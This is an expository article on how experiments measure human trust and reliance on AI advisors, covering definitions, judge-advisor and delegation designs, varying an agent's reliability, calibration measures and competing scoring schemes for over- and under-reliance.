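# Varying an AI agent's trustworthiness to measure human trust, and the problem of missing correct answers

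## What do trust, reliance and trustworthiness mean in these experiments?

Research on human trust in AI agents studies how far people depend on software that advises them or acts for them, and whether they depend on it as much as they should. The agent may be a chatbot that recommends an answer, a program that flags findings on an X-ray, or a system that writes and sends a reply. The field grew out of older work on automation in aircraft, ships and factories, where people had relied on machines too much in some cases and too little in others. Lee and See (2004) give examples of each in *Trust in automation*. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

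Experimenters test whether trust follows performance by giving people agents of differing quality and observing what they do with each. The most exact versions of this method score every decision against a known correct answer, but many of the questions people bring to an AI agent have no known answer. How much that matters depends on what an experiment is meant to measure, and the terms used to describe this can be confusing.

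### Trust and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another", based on an expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first party, whether or not the first party can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. Trust also requires another party, so a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather.

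Lee and See adapted the idea to machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is a behaviour, while Mayer's "willingness" is an intention, one step after the attitude. The difference between the two accounts matters little to an experimenter, because in both, trust is a state of mind that nobody can infer with certainty from an action. Trust, then, is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to what the agent does, because they expect it to do well. Reliance is following the agent's advice or letting it act.

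Researchers have not always kept to this. In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) reviewed 83 papers and found that only 22 defined trust, in 11 different ways. Twelve studies put nothing at stake for the participant, so it is doubtful that they measured trust in Mayer's sense. Researchers also use the word "reliance" inconsistently. Some use it only for asking for advice and call following the advice "compliance", while Vereschak and colleagues swap the meanings of the two words between one part of their review and another.

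Trust and reliance usually go together, but people can trust a source without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students about where they turn for help with coursework. One trusted the teaching assistants, who know the subject, but didn't ask them for fear of being a bother. Another thought AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway because no one else was available at 2 AM. These interviews show that both patterns occur, but eight are too few to show how common either is.

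Mayer and colleagues offer a reason for such gaps. In their model, a person weighs trust against the risk they see in the situation, and acts only if the trust is greater. Someone might therefore take an agent's word about a restaurant but not about a dose of medicine, even if they trust it equally in both cases. Time pressure, a lack of alternatives or the wish to conform can also lead people to act as if they trust an agent when they don't.

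### Trustworthiness, actual and perceived

Trust and reliance describe the person, while trustworthiness is the agent's actual ability to do what someone trusts it to do in a given setting. The setting matters because ability in one task may not carry over to another. Mayer and colleagues insist that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete until one adds "to do what?"

People can't observe this ability directly. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, therefore distinguish actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness, which is a person's estimate of it. People base this estimate on different cues, such as their experience with the system or a certificate, so two people can judge the same system differently.

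Actual trustworthiness thus affects perceived trustworthiness, which affects trust, which affects reliance. Suppose an experimenter makes an agent much worse and participants follow it just as often. They may not have noticed the change, they may have noticed but remained just as willing to depend on the agent, or they may have lost trust in it but followed it because they had no better option. Measuring reliance alone can't distinguish these explanations, so some experimenters also ask participants how accurate they think the agent is. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 people this and scripted the AI's outputs to control its actual accuracy. Participants' decisions to use the AI depended mainly on their beliefs about its accuracy, and those beliefs lagged behind the evidence.

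The usual stand-in for trustworthiness is reliability, the share of the agent's answers that are correct. It is convenient because experimenters can set it as a single number, but Mayer and colleagues count benevolence and integrity as parts of trustworthiness alongside ability, and reliability measures neither. An incompetent advisor and a deceitful one can be equally reliable, though few people would want to treat them alike. This distinction came up in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, where Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot deliberately argue for the wrong answer, then asked participants whether it had made errors or had followed instructions to mislead. The two explanations got almost the same average rating, 5.7 and 5.9.

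### The standard experiment

Picture an agent that advises on 50 questions, each with two possible answers, and is right on 40 of them. Its reliability is 80%. Real experiments use similar figures; in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for instance, the AI was accurate on 75% of trials. One of the 50 questions might be whether Rome or New York lies further north. (It is Rome.)

The most common way to study reliance on such an agent step by step is the judge-advisor setup. It began in research on how people take advice from one another, and as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts, studies that put an AI in the advisor's place surged around 2020. The participant is the judge, who makes the decision, and the agent is the advisor. A single question runs like this:

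1. The participant reads the question, chooses an answer and says how confident she is. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used a seven-point scale for the confidence.
2. The agent's answer appears, sometimes with an explanation.
3. The participant answers again, and again rates her confidence.
4. In some experiments she then learns the correct answer. This last step is feedback.

Comparing a participant's first and second answers shows how the advice affected her. If she began with New York, read that the agent favoured Rome, and ended with Rome, she switched to the agent's answer. If she had said Rome from the start, her final answer doesn't show whether she relied on the agent, because she would probably have given it anyway. A participant who gets 60% right by herself, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, should disagree with the 80% accurate agent on about 22 of the 50 questions.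 She can switch to its answer only on those questions, so the other 28 or so can't show whether she relies on it.

The details differ between experiments. Jones and colleagues collected participants' initial answers to all 30 two-option questions, then let each participant discuss five of the questions with the advisor for up to five minutes per question, so the advisor could argue for its answers as well as state them.

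#### Advice from the start

In the one-step version, participants see the question and the advice together and answer once. This is closer to ordinary life, where few people write down their own view before they look at a recommendation. Vereschak and colleagues counted 46 studies that presented a recommendation for participants to accept or reject, and 14 that recorded a first answer. Studies of appropriate reliance, which means following the agent when it is right and not when it is wrong, more often use the two-step version. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found that 20 of 22 such studies used the two-step version and four used the one-step version; some used both.

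The one-step version does not record the participant's unaided judgement. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) treats that judgement as something to infer with a statistical model. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to compare participants with a control group that answers without any AI. If half the control group chooses New York, but only a fifth of the people who see the agent recommend Rome do, the advice has reduced New York's share by 30 percentage points out of a possible 50, an acceptance rate of 60%. This is an estimate for the group and does not show which individuals changed their minds.

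Asking participants for a first answer can also change the behaviour under study. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists check X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings with the help of an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the tool's output agreed with the tool less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnosis. An earlier experiment with lay participants found no such difference, so the effect is not universal. Still, a reliance rate measured in a two-step experiment may not hold for people who see the advice straight away.

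#### Handing over the question

In delegation, the participant gets no advice. She decides whether to leave the question to the agent before she knows its answer, so she can base her decision only on what she believes about the agent and how the question looks to her. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025), a theoretical paper, models people in this position as grouping together cases that look the same to them, then delegating or keeping each group as a whole.

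Of the three designs, this one comes closest to trust as Mayer and colleagues define it. Someone who reads the agent's answer, "Rome", may remember a map and agree, so she doesn't need to trust the agent. Someone who hands over the question without seeing the agent's answer can't check it this way. People may well make this distinction themselves. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) asked participants separately which advisor they would consult about what to say and which they would let write and send the reply for them. They could answer "None of them" to either question.

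Biswas and colleagues use "delegation" to mean that a participant accepts the AI's output instead of acting independently, which elsewhere would count as following advice.

### Questionnaires and behaviour as evidence

Trust is a state of mind and reliance is an action, so they call for different evidence. Mayer and colleagues concluded in 1995 that researchers need a survey to measure willingness to be vulnerable, but have to observe behaviour to measure risk-taking. Vereschak and colleagues therefore recommend calling measures such as switching rates "trust-related behavioral measures", to avoid confusing them with trust itself.

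Questionnaires also have weaknesses. In that review, 32 papers used multi-question surveys, with 21 different questionnaires among them. In 19 of these papers, the researchers had changed words or dropped questions, mostly without checking that the questionnaire still worked. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes two better instruments, a 12-item scale and a three-item short form, which McGrath and colleagues tested on current AI applications. Scores on both changed when the experimenters varied how trustworthy the system was, and the short form predicted whether people intended to rely on the system, which is different from actual reliance.

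People's ratings of an advisor and their behaviour can point in different directions, as they did for Jones and colleagues. One group of participants had an advisor that argued for the wrong answer on the first four questions, and they saw the correct answer each time. At the end they rated how likely they would be to follow it in a real situation, and gave it 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for an advisor that had been right all four times. Yet 61% of them switched to its answer on the fifth question. This isn't clear evidence of reliance without trust, because participants felt very unsure about the fifth question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance on such questions. Participants also gave the rating after they had seen the fifth answer. Even so, an experimenter with only the ratings would have expected far less reliance than there was, and the behaviour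 alone wouldn't have shown how poorly people thought of the advisor.

### What is true, what the experimenter has on file, and what the participant learns

The 80% in the running example depends on somebody knowing which answers are right. The ground truth is the correct answer to a question, where there is one, and the answer key is the experimenter's record of it. The two will match for Rome and New York unless someone makes a typing error, but they may differ for the dogs' X-rays. Each dog either had the condition or did not, so there was a ground truth, but Fogliato and colleagues built their key from the independent readings of 10 to 13 radiologists. They counted a finding as present if at least half of the radiologists had reported it. Agreement among the radiologists was 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which counts as weak; the researchers had deliberately chosen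 many disputed images to make the task hard. When they report that the AI outperformed their participants, they mean that it matched the radiologists' vote more often.

Errors in the key carry over into the agent's score. If 5 of the 50 entries in the running example are wrong, an agent that scores 40 may have answered anywhere from 35 to 45 questions correctly. The experimenter therefore knows only that its true reliability is between 70% and 90%.

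Experiments also differ in how much participants are told about the agent's reliability. The experimenter may tell them that the agent is right 80% of the time, which is its stated reliability, or say nothing and let them form an impression from what they see, which is its observed reliability. Jones and colleagues fixed their advisor's accuracy over the first four questions at 100%, 50% or 0%, and told participants only that it "may not always be correct".

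Feedback determines how much people can observe about the agent's accuracy. A participant usually learns whether her own answer was right, and if the question had two options, she can work out whether the agent's was. If she stuck with New York against the agent's advice and learns that she was wrong, she knows the agent was right. She learns much less from a score at the end of a block of questions, because she can guess at the agent's general accuracy but doesn't know where it failed. With no feedback, she has only her own knowledge to go on, so she can spot a mistake about Rome only if she is already sure of the answer.

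An experiment without feedback can therefore still have an answer key. Jones and colleagues ran the same procedure twice and had the full key both times, but showed participants the correct answers in only one run. In the running example, the experimenter can likewise score all 50 decisions, even though the participant goes home convinced that the agent was right about half the time.

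## Why must the experimenter change how trustworthy the agent is?

Adding explanations to an agent's advice may make participants trust it more, but that is an improvement only if the agent deserved more trust than they were giving it. If its advice was no better than chance, the explanations did harm. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, argues that most studies of AI explanations can't establish whether the explanations helped or harmed. In these studies, researchers show people a model with an explanation, give them a trust questionnaire and treat a higher score as a success, usually without knowing how much trust the model deserves.

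A good explanation of a bad model should lower trust. The experimenter needs a bad model as well as a good one to test this, so Miller wants the agent's trustworthiness to vary within the experiment. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, still describe this as a typical way to test whether trust is appropriate, although they think researchers often apply it to decisions where nobody can know the correct answer.

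Miller sorts the possible outcomes like this:

| | The agent is trustworthy | The agent is not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| The person trusts it | Warranted trust | Unwarranted trust |
| The person distrusts it | Unwarranted distrust | Warranted distrust |

Miller admits that the table is too simple, since trust comes in degrees and changes over time. The table also puts everyone who trusts a trustworthy agent in the top-left cell, including someone who trusts it for a bad reason. But Miller says that trust is warranted only if the agent's trustworthiness causes it. Watching one person use one trustworthy agent won't show why that person trusts it, so the experimenter has to make the agent less trustworthy and see whether the person still trusts it.

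### The three-step test

Miller had already helped to propose such a test in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021). It has three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the agent.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, for example by handicapping it, improving its predictions or replacing it with a system that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

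The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

The experimenter must change the agent's trustworthiness to test whether it causes people's trust. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a polished interface. A company with a large budget can afford both an accurate model and an attractive screen design, so across many products, accuracy and good design will tend to go together. People who look only at the design will therefore tend to trust the more accurate products, and a researcher who merely compared products might conclude that these people are good judges of accuracy. But if the company made the model worse and left the design alone, they would trust it just as much. Their trust was therefore unwarranted even while the model was good, although it did them no harm then.

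Participants must see enough of the changed agent to notice the difference, or unchanged trust will only show that they had no new information. The direction of the change also matters. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) describes an experiment in which one system fell from perfect reliability to 80% while another stayed at 80% throughout. Participants thought the first was less reliable, although by then the two were equally reliable. A before-and-after comparison therefore mixes people's reaction to the agent's current quality with their reaction to the drop. Giving different agents to different groups avoids this problem.

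### What else the experiment needs

Varying the agent's trustworthiness is one of four requirements in Miller's paper. Participants must also do a task whose results the experimenter can measure, and they must know that they could lose something by trusting wrongly. To observe trust in participants' behavior as well as ask them about it, the experimenter must give them a real choice about whether to rely on the agent.

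In an older experiment called the trust fall game, the machine's trustworthiness doesn't vary. Participants watch the machine work, then decide whether to leave problems to it or solve them themselves. Their choices show how willing they are to rely on the machine, but nobody has established how much they should rely on it. If an explanation makes them more willing, the experimenter can't tell whether that is good or bad.

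### Choosing between two agents

In one design Miller recommends, participants get to know two agents of different quality, but nobody tells them which is better. They then choose an agent for each of a series of new tasks, without seeing what either would answer. Half the participants meet the better agent first and half meet it second, so that the order favours neither. If an explanation helps people judge the agents, participants who see it should pick the better one more often than those who don't.

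Miller takes the idea from *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2021), in which Huber, Weitz and colleagues used a simpler version. They trained three agents to play Pacman. One learned to maximise its score, another was trained to pursue only the special pills that make ghosts edible, and the third received an extra penalty whenever a ghost caught it. The researchers recorded 10,000 steps of play by each agent and ranked the agents by their average scores in the game, so they didn't need to know the correct move in any particular situation.

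The 133 participants watched short video summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning 10 cents for each correct choice. Some videos showed the moments when the choice of move mattered most, and others showed moments picked at random. With the important moments, participants got about 2.1 of the three comparisons right on average. With random moments they got 1.6, barely more than the 1.5 expected from guessing. Some participants also saw highlighting on the parts of the screen that had influenced the agent, but this made no significant difference to their choices.

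A later experiment, *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), shows why it is worth measuring participants' choices between agents as well as their understanding. Its explanations roughly doubled participants' scores on a test of whether they understood the agents' strategies, from 0.8 to 1.65 points, but didn't make their trust better calibrated when they had to choose between agents.

### Choosing between the agent and oneself

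The alternative is to give each participant one agent and let them delegate questions to it or answer them themselves. In the running example, one group might get the agent that is right on 80% of questions, and another group a copy the experimenter has degraded to 50% by adding random errors. To test an explanation, the experimenter needs four groups, so that each agent is used both with and without the explanation.

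Suppose that without explanations, participants hand over half the questions whether the agent is good or bad. A helpful explanation might raise that share to 70% for the good agent and lower it to 30% for the bad one. A merely persuasive explanation might raise it to 70% for both. If the experimenter tested only the good agent, the two explanations would look equally useful.

With this design, participants' confidence in themselves affects the results and can hide what they think of the agent. *Understanding Is Key* (2018) describes experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which operators turned to unreliable automation when they could no longer manage by hand, even though they may have had a low opinion of it. Having participants choose between two agents removes this influence, but a participant who distrusts both still has to pick one, and her choice looks like trust.

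Miller also describes a study by Hussein and colleagues that combined the two designs. Each participant worked with a better and a worse agent in turn, and could always choose to rely on herself instead. Participants also filled in a trust questionnaire at intervals. Researchers can use such data to estimate how much of the effect of reliability on reliance comes from changes in the trust that people report.

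### Can a ten-cent bonus create risk?

Participants in a laboratory usually lose nothing by trusting a bad agent. Miller's main remedy is to pay them a bonus for good results, on top of their basic fee. Miller argues that the chance of losing even a few cents is enough to count as risk, citing experiments in which small bonuses changed how people behaved in economic games. Points in a game may also work. In one of Miller's own experiments, participants set up a leaderboard, and some asked to play again without pay so that they could climb it. Experimenters can also deceive people into thinking they are at risk, but this raises ethical problems.

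Jacovi and colleagues are stricter and want tasks that take real effort and could end badly for the person, because someone who is already sure of the answer doesn't depend on the agent. They found that only two or three of seven question sets commonly used to test explanations met both conditions.

Small stakes can make people care about the result, but people who trust an agent with 10 cents might not trust it with their health. Miller warns against assuming from laboratory results that they would. Direct evidence on stakes is mixed. Wischnewski and colleagues cite one study in which people judged a detector of fraudulent websites less trustworthy when failure had more severe consequences, and another that found no effect of stakes. The difference in trust between two agents probably carries over to serious decisions better than the level of trust in either. If higher stakes make everyone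 more cautious by the same amount, the difference stays the same. It might even grow if people with more to lose examine the agents more closely.

### Right order, wrong level

Wischnewski and colleagues searched more than 1,000 papers and found 96 that had tried to calibrate people's trust in an automated system. Most varied what the system could do, usually by changing its reliability. One experiment gave participants systems that were right 60, 70, 80 or 90% of the time. In another, a single system's reliability dropped from 100% to 67%, then 50%, then 0%. A third put snow on the road in a driving simulator, which made the self-driving system less reliable.

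The survey included only studies that defined the system's ability and compared trust with it, so these figures don't show that trust research in general varies the agent. Studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation were left out. Just two medical papers qualified. The researchers noticed that many others in medicine had tried to raise trust regardless of how good the system was, and Miller's complaint still applies to those.

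Even the studies that did vary reliability often drew conclusions that were too strong. They most commonly checked whether people rated the more reliable system as more trustworthy. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), for example, reports that participants who saw accuracy figures for two models rated the better one as more trustworthy, and takes this as a sign that calibration is "at least somewhat feasible". Wischnewski and colleagues object that such a result shows only that people ranked the systems correctly. People may still trust both systems too much, or both too little.

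Several researchers instead calculate the correlation between trust and reliability across a range of levels. This uses more information than a single comparison, but it has the same blind spot. Imagine three people who estimate the reliability of four agents:

| | 60% agent | 70% agent | 80% agent | 90% agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's estimate | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Ben's estimate | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
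| Carla's estimate | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

All three have a correlation of 1, but only Ana is calibrated. Ben overestimates every agent, while Carla underestimates the weaker ones and overestimates the best. *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?* (Merritt, Lee and colleagues, 2015) calls this responsiveness "trust sensitivity" and acknowledges that a very sensitive person can overreact. The three-step test has the same limitation. Ben's trust is warranted because it would change if the agent changed, but it is too high at every level. Some researchers now assess sensitivity and calibration separately, as in *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026).

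People do misjudge how much to trust a system. Wischnewski and colleagues report that in some studies participants could tell good systems from bad ones, yet over-trusted the bad and under-trusted the good. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) reports that people often underestimate imperfect automation, possibly because they expect machines to be flawless and judge each error harshly. These findings conflict for unreliable systems, so an experimenter can't assume the same bias every time and correct for it.

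#### Putting trust and reliability on one scale

To detect that someone trusts an agent too much or too little, the experimenter needs to compare trust with reliability directly, but a trust rating of 5 out of 7 can't be compared with a reliability of 80%. *CRiDiT* (2026), a system that monitors trust during use, subtracts its estimate of the agent's trustworthiness from its estimate of the user's trust. It counts a difference above the designer's chosen threshold as over-trust. The subtraction makes sense only if equal numbers mean that trust matches trustworthiness.

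A simpler solution is to ask people what percentage of the agent's answers they think are correct. Their estimates may come close to measuring trust itself. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), participants' accuracy estimates and trust ratings had a correlation of 0.87, though this may be partly because they answered similar questions together. People's beliefs can also become more accurate without changing their behaviour. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment in which information about a system helped people judge its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice.

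#### Comparing behaviour with the ideal

The remaining approach is to calculate what participants should do and measure how far they depart from it. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which people searched images for dangerous vehicles and earned credit for both speed and accuracy. For each image, they could check it themselves or leave it to an automated aid. Because the researchers knew how reliable the aid was, they could calculate that leaving it 18 images was too many and 10 was too few. This gives an absolute standard, and it can identify over-reliance even with a single agent, provided the experimenter knows that agent's reliability.

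How much a participant should rely on the agent depends on her own accuracy as well as the agent's. Someone who gets 60% right by herself, and can't tell which questions she will get wrong, should hand over all 50 questions whether the agent is right 70% or 90% of the time. An experimenter who expected her to treat those two agents differently would wrongly conclude that her trust is badly calibrated. To make the ideal behaviour differ, the experimenter needs one agent that is more accurate than the participant and one that is less accurate.

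Effort complicates this further. Let *p* be the participant's own accuracy, *r* the agent's reliability, *b* the bonus for a correct answer, and *c* what it would be worth to her to avoid the work of answering. She does best to hand over the question whenever

*r* > *p* − *c*/*b*

If *p* is 60%, the bonus is 10 cents and avoiding the effort is worth 2 cents to her, a participant should accept any agent that is right more than 40% of the time. With a one-dollar bonus, the threshold rises to 58%. A participant who always relies on an agent that is right 50% of the time may therefore seem to over-trust it when the bonus is 10 cents, although she is only saving effort. Larger bonuses reduce this problem, and so does asking her how reliable she thinks the agent is.

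*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a game that would record stated trust, reliance and the agent's capability side by side, but has no results yet. Participants sort shapes on a conveyor belt and decide what share to give to a robot that can handle 20, 50 or 80% of them in time. Even in this game, a share that matches the robot's capability isn't necessarily the best one. The belt's speed is set so that each participant can sort about 80% of the shapes alone, so she would probably score best by giving the robot roughly the 20% she would otherwise miss, whichever robot she has.

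These agent-level measures don't show whether people notice when a particular piece of advice is wrong. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), participants trusted the more reliable automation more, as they should, but were no better or worse at rejecting its bad advice than that of the less reliable automation. The researchers could see this only because they knew whether each piece of advice was correct.

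### Can a field study measure trust?

Researchers usually can't alter an agent that people depend on in their jobs. Miller accepts that his designs won't work in such settings and concludes that without varying the agent's trustworthiness, "we are not truly measuring trust".

Taken literally, Miller's claim conflicts with the definitions in the same paper, under which a person can trust an agent that isn't trustworthy. Miller also accepts the trust fall game, which doesn't vary the machine's quality, as a way to measure trust. A researcher could ask radiologists what they expect of an X-ray program, watch how often they accept its findings, and learn a good deal about their trust without changing the program. But the researcher couldn't establish whether that trust is warranted, and Miller's claim is right if it is limited to that question.

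*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) acknowledges that assessing calibration directly requires independent evidence of how well the system performs, which the study didn't collect. Instead, it asked users to judge whether their own trust matched the system's performance, so someone misled by a polished interface could sincerely report a match.

Even the narrower claim is a little too strong, because the causal argument requires only that the agent's quality vary, not that the experimenter vary it. Software updates can make an agent better or worse, and real snow affects self-driving cars much as simulated snow does. But other things tend to change at the same time. Drivers are more careful in snow whether or not they trust the car, and a new version of a program may come with a new design and an enthusiastic announcement. Researchers also have little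 experience to draw on, since Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among the 96 papers they examined.

Field studies have the real stakes that laboratories struggle to imitate. If a hospital first introduced an upgraded version of its X-ray program in a few randomly chosen departments, and kept the screens the same, researchers would have both real risk and a fair comparison. They would still need to find out whether the new version was better on that hospital's patients.

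## What can be measured when the correct answers are known?

In the item-level design, participants work with one imperfect agent, and the experimenter uses the answer key to mark each piece of advice as right or wrong. For example, an agent that is right on 40 of 50 questions gives good advice 40 times and bad advice 10 times, so the experimenter can study how people respond to each without building a second agent. Miller sees an advantage in this design because it gives researchers finer control over how they measure calibration.

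With an answer key, the experimenter can score every decision. Suppose the agent recommends New York when the correct answer is Rome. A participant who follows the recommendation is over-relying on the agent, and one who rejects it is relying appropriately. If the agent recommends Rome, following the recommendation is appropriate reliance and rejecting it is under-reliance.

Without an answer key, researchers can still count how often people's final answers match the agent's, or how often they switch to its answer after disagreeing. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls these measures the agreement fraction and the switch fraction. Both go up when people follow more advice, whether the advice is good or bad.

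### Taking good advice and resisting bad advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two rates in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Raees and Papangelis found these rates in nearly half of the 22 studies they reviewed. Both rates need the two-step version of the experiment because they count only questions where the participant's first answer differed from the agent's.

- Relative AI reliance looks at the questions where the participant was wrong at first and the agent was right. It is the share of these on which she switched to the right answer.
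- Relative self-reliance looks at the questions where she was right at first and the agent was wrong. It is the share of these on which she kept her answer.

Suppose a participant answers a long series of two-option questions and disagrees with the agent on 60 of them. The agent was right on 40, and she switched to its answer on 30 of those. She was right on the other 20 and kept her answer on 8 of them.

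Relative AI reliance = 30/40 = 0.75

Relative self-reliance = 8/20 = 0.40

A perfect score would be 1 on both measures. This participant took most of the good advice, but she also took 12 of the 20 pieces of bad advice. Her switch fraction, 42 out of 60, doesn't show this difference because it counts good and bad advice together.

Questions on which the person and the agent agreed from the start can't be used to measure reliance. Schemmer and colleagues also give an ethical reason for leaving them out, which is that it matters whether an AI led someone into a mistake or they would have made the same mistake alone.

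Either rate is easy to misread on its own. In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a simple classifier. Without explanations, relative self-reliance was 71.9%, which they took as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But relative AI reliance was only 29.6%, so participants also rejected about 70% of the right advice. They mostly kept their own answers, whether the advice was right or wrong.

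Without explanations, people accepted right and wrong advice almost equally often (29.6% and 28.1% of the time). Another group, who saw the words that had most influenced the classifier highlighted, accepted 38.9% of the right advice and 30.5% of the wrong advice. The highlighting may therefore have helped people tell right advice from wrong, although the increase for right advice only just reached statistical significance.

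*Beyond AI advice* borrows a method from research on perception to combine the two acceptance rates. It treats accepting right advice as a "hit" and accepting wrong advice as a "false alarm", then calculates a measure of discrimination called *d′*:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The imaginary participant has a hit rate of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.60, so her *d′* is about 0.4. Someone who accepts 90% of right advice and 81% of wrong advice has about the same *d′*. That person is just as good at telling right advice from wrong, but more willing to follow advice in general.

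#### The shortage of wrong advice

A reliable agent makes few of the errors this design needs. In the running example, a participant who gets 60% right by herself can expect only 6 questions out of 50 where she is right and the agent is wrong. Her relative self-reliance would depend on those six decisions.

Researchers often give people more wrong advice than the agent would normally produce. Schemmer and colleagues' classifier was right on about 86% of reviews, but they chose 16 reviews so that it was right on exactly half. This gave them enough errors to study, but it made the classifier no more accurate than guessing. Participants got about 55% right on their own, so it was reasonable of them to reject most of its advice. People might treat the same classifier differently if they saw it perform at its usual level.

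### Three schools of scoring

A first answer, a piece of advice and a final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis show how three schools of researchers label them:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance |
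| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
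| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial reliance |

Ten of the 22 studies used traditional scoring, ten used the appropriateness scoring that Schemmer and colleagues introduced, and two used dominance scoring, which measures whether the technology's influence did good or harm.

The choice can greatly change the result. Suppose a participant never reads the agent's advice. She gets 60% right, the agent gets 80% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Of the 50 questions, both are right on 24, only the agent is right on 16, only she is right on 6, and both are wrong on 4.

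Traditional scoring compares the advice with only her final answer. It would record over-reliance on 4 of the 10 questions where the agent was wrong, a rate of 40%, even though she didn't rely on the agent at all. Appropriateness scoring describes her behaviour correctly, with a relative AI reliance of 0 and a relative self-reliance of 1. Dominance scoring has a category for ignoring the agent, but would still label the four shared mistakes "detrimental reliance".

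Traditional scoring works in the one-step version, where there is no first answer to record. It also suits a hospital that mainly wants to know how many of an AI's errors its doctors fail to catch, whether or not the doctors would have made the same errors alone. Because it counts those errors too, it doesn't measure the agent's influence.

The word "over-reliance" can mislead readers comparing studies because its meaning depends on the scoring method. In dominance scoring, it means giving up one's own answer for the agent's, even when doing so is beneficial. Under traditional scoring, that beneficial decision would count as appropriate.

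### More discerning, or just more cautious?

Many attempts to improve how people rely on AI consist of some kind of warning. A warning can reduce over-reliance by making people follow less of both correct and incorrect advice. Researchers can tell whether this has happened only if they know the correct answers.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson tested this with 400 participants. Each answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had prepared good and bad advice for each question and randomly chose which to show.

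One group of participants saw the plain advice. A second saw it with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it, and a third saw it with the words the model was least certain of highlighted in red and pink. A fourth saw an argument for an answer but not the answer itself, so on the bean questions they had to do the last step of the calculation themselves.

The rates below follow from the paper's results. For the bean estimates, advice counts as helpful if it was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, and a participant counts as following the advice if they moved their estimate towards it at all.

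| | Logic: helpful advice followed | Logic: unhelpful advice followed | Beans: helpful advice followed | Beans: unhelpful advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

People followed unhelpful advice less often with every intervention, on both tasks. But in several cases they also followed helpful advice less often. On the bean questions, leaving the answer implicit reduced over-reliance from 85% to 57%, but it also reduced useful reliance from 91% to 67%. Without the correct answers, the researchers would have seen only that people moved towards the advice less often, and could not have told whether the intervention had reduced over-reliance or caused under-reliance.

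The evidence for this trade-off is stronger for the bean questions, where both changes were statistically significant. On the logic questions, highlighting uncertain words significantly reduced over-reliance, but the fall in useful reliance, from 66% to 52%, could be due to chance.

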